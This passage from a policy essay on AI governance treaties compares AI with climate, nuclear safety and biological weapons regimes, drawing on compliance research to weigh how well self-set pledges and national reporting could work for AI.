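Researchers have tried to separate a treaty's influence from states' existing inclination to comply by comparing states that accepted an obligation with similar states that did not. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments which had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments usually kept it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that much of this was selection, because the governments that accepted the rule were already inclined to follow it. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then matched similar states and still found an effect. Their exchange suggests that a treaty can both attract states already inclined to comply and change how states behave, and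 that a simple count of kept promises will exaggerate its influence.

The comparison would be harder for AI. Only a handful of states lead in AI, so a researcher could not find a close match for China that had stayed outside the treaty. Researchers would have the same problem with companies, because SB 53 applies to every large developer that meets its thresholds.

A shallow promise can also become deep later. A state that already tests every frontier model its agencies use might pledge to keep doing so. If a rival then pulled ahead, the state would be tempted to skip the tests, and the pledge would require something it no longer wanted to do. Companies' revisions show that existing safety practices do not always last, so a promise to continue one may have some value, though a state might still break it without an enforcer.

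Reporting can be useful even if the pledge changes nothing. CBW Events notes that preparing a biological weapons declaration makes a government find out what is happening in its own laboratories. It also brings together ministries that rarely discuss the subject with each other. Many governments know little about AI development on their territory, so a first report could help them even if nobody else read it.

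A treaty could include a request that each state mark which measures in its pledge are new, which would make the objection easier to test. Some states would exaggerate, as governments can with projected emissions. But a claim that a testing law passed after the treaty is easy to check, unlike a claim about what would have happened without the treaty.

### How closely AI resembles the three cases

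Climate change resembles AI in that one country's conduct can harm all the others, and countries give something up by holding back. But a country gains little strategic advantage from emitting more carbon dioxide than its rivals, while many governments see a lead in AI as a source of military and economic power. States will therefore probably face more pressure to weaken an AI pledge than a climate pledge. The climate record also makes self-set pledges look more transparent than they would be for AI, because nothing in AI safety is as easy to measure as emissions.

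Nuclear safety is a better comparison for commercial AI development. In both industries, few operators run large facilities, and a serious accident would hurt them and their governments. But AI lacks the nuclear industry's decades of engineering standards, so reviewers would have less to compare a state's report with. A company also has more to gain from releasing an untested model before its rivals than from running an unsafe reactor.

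Biological weapons are the closest comparison for secret government AI laboratories. The same biological research can serve defence or attack, outsiders struggle to tell which, and a government breaking its word has a strong incentive to file a reassuring declaration. AI may be easier to monitor in one way, since training a frontier model takes a large data centre and a biological laboratory can be small. But a copy of a finished model takes up almost no space.

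AI also changes much faster than any of these subjects. Parties to the Paris Agreement set new targets every five years, and the next nuclear safety review is in April 2029. An AI developer may release several frontier models in a year, so if it reported only as often as states do on nuclear safety, each report would mostly describe models it had already replaced.
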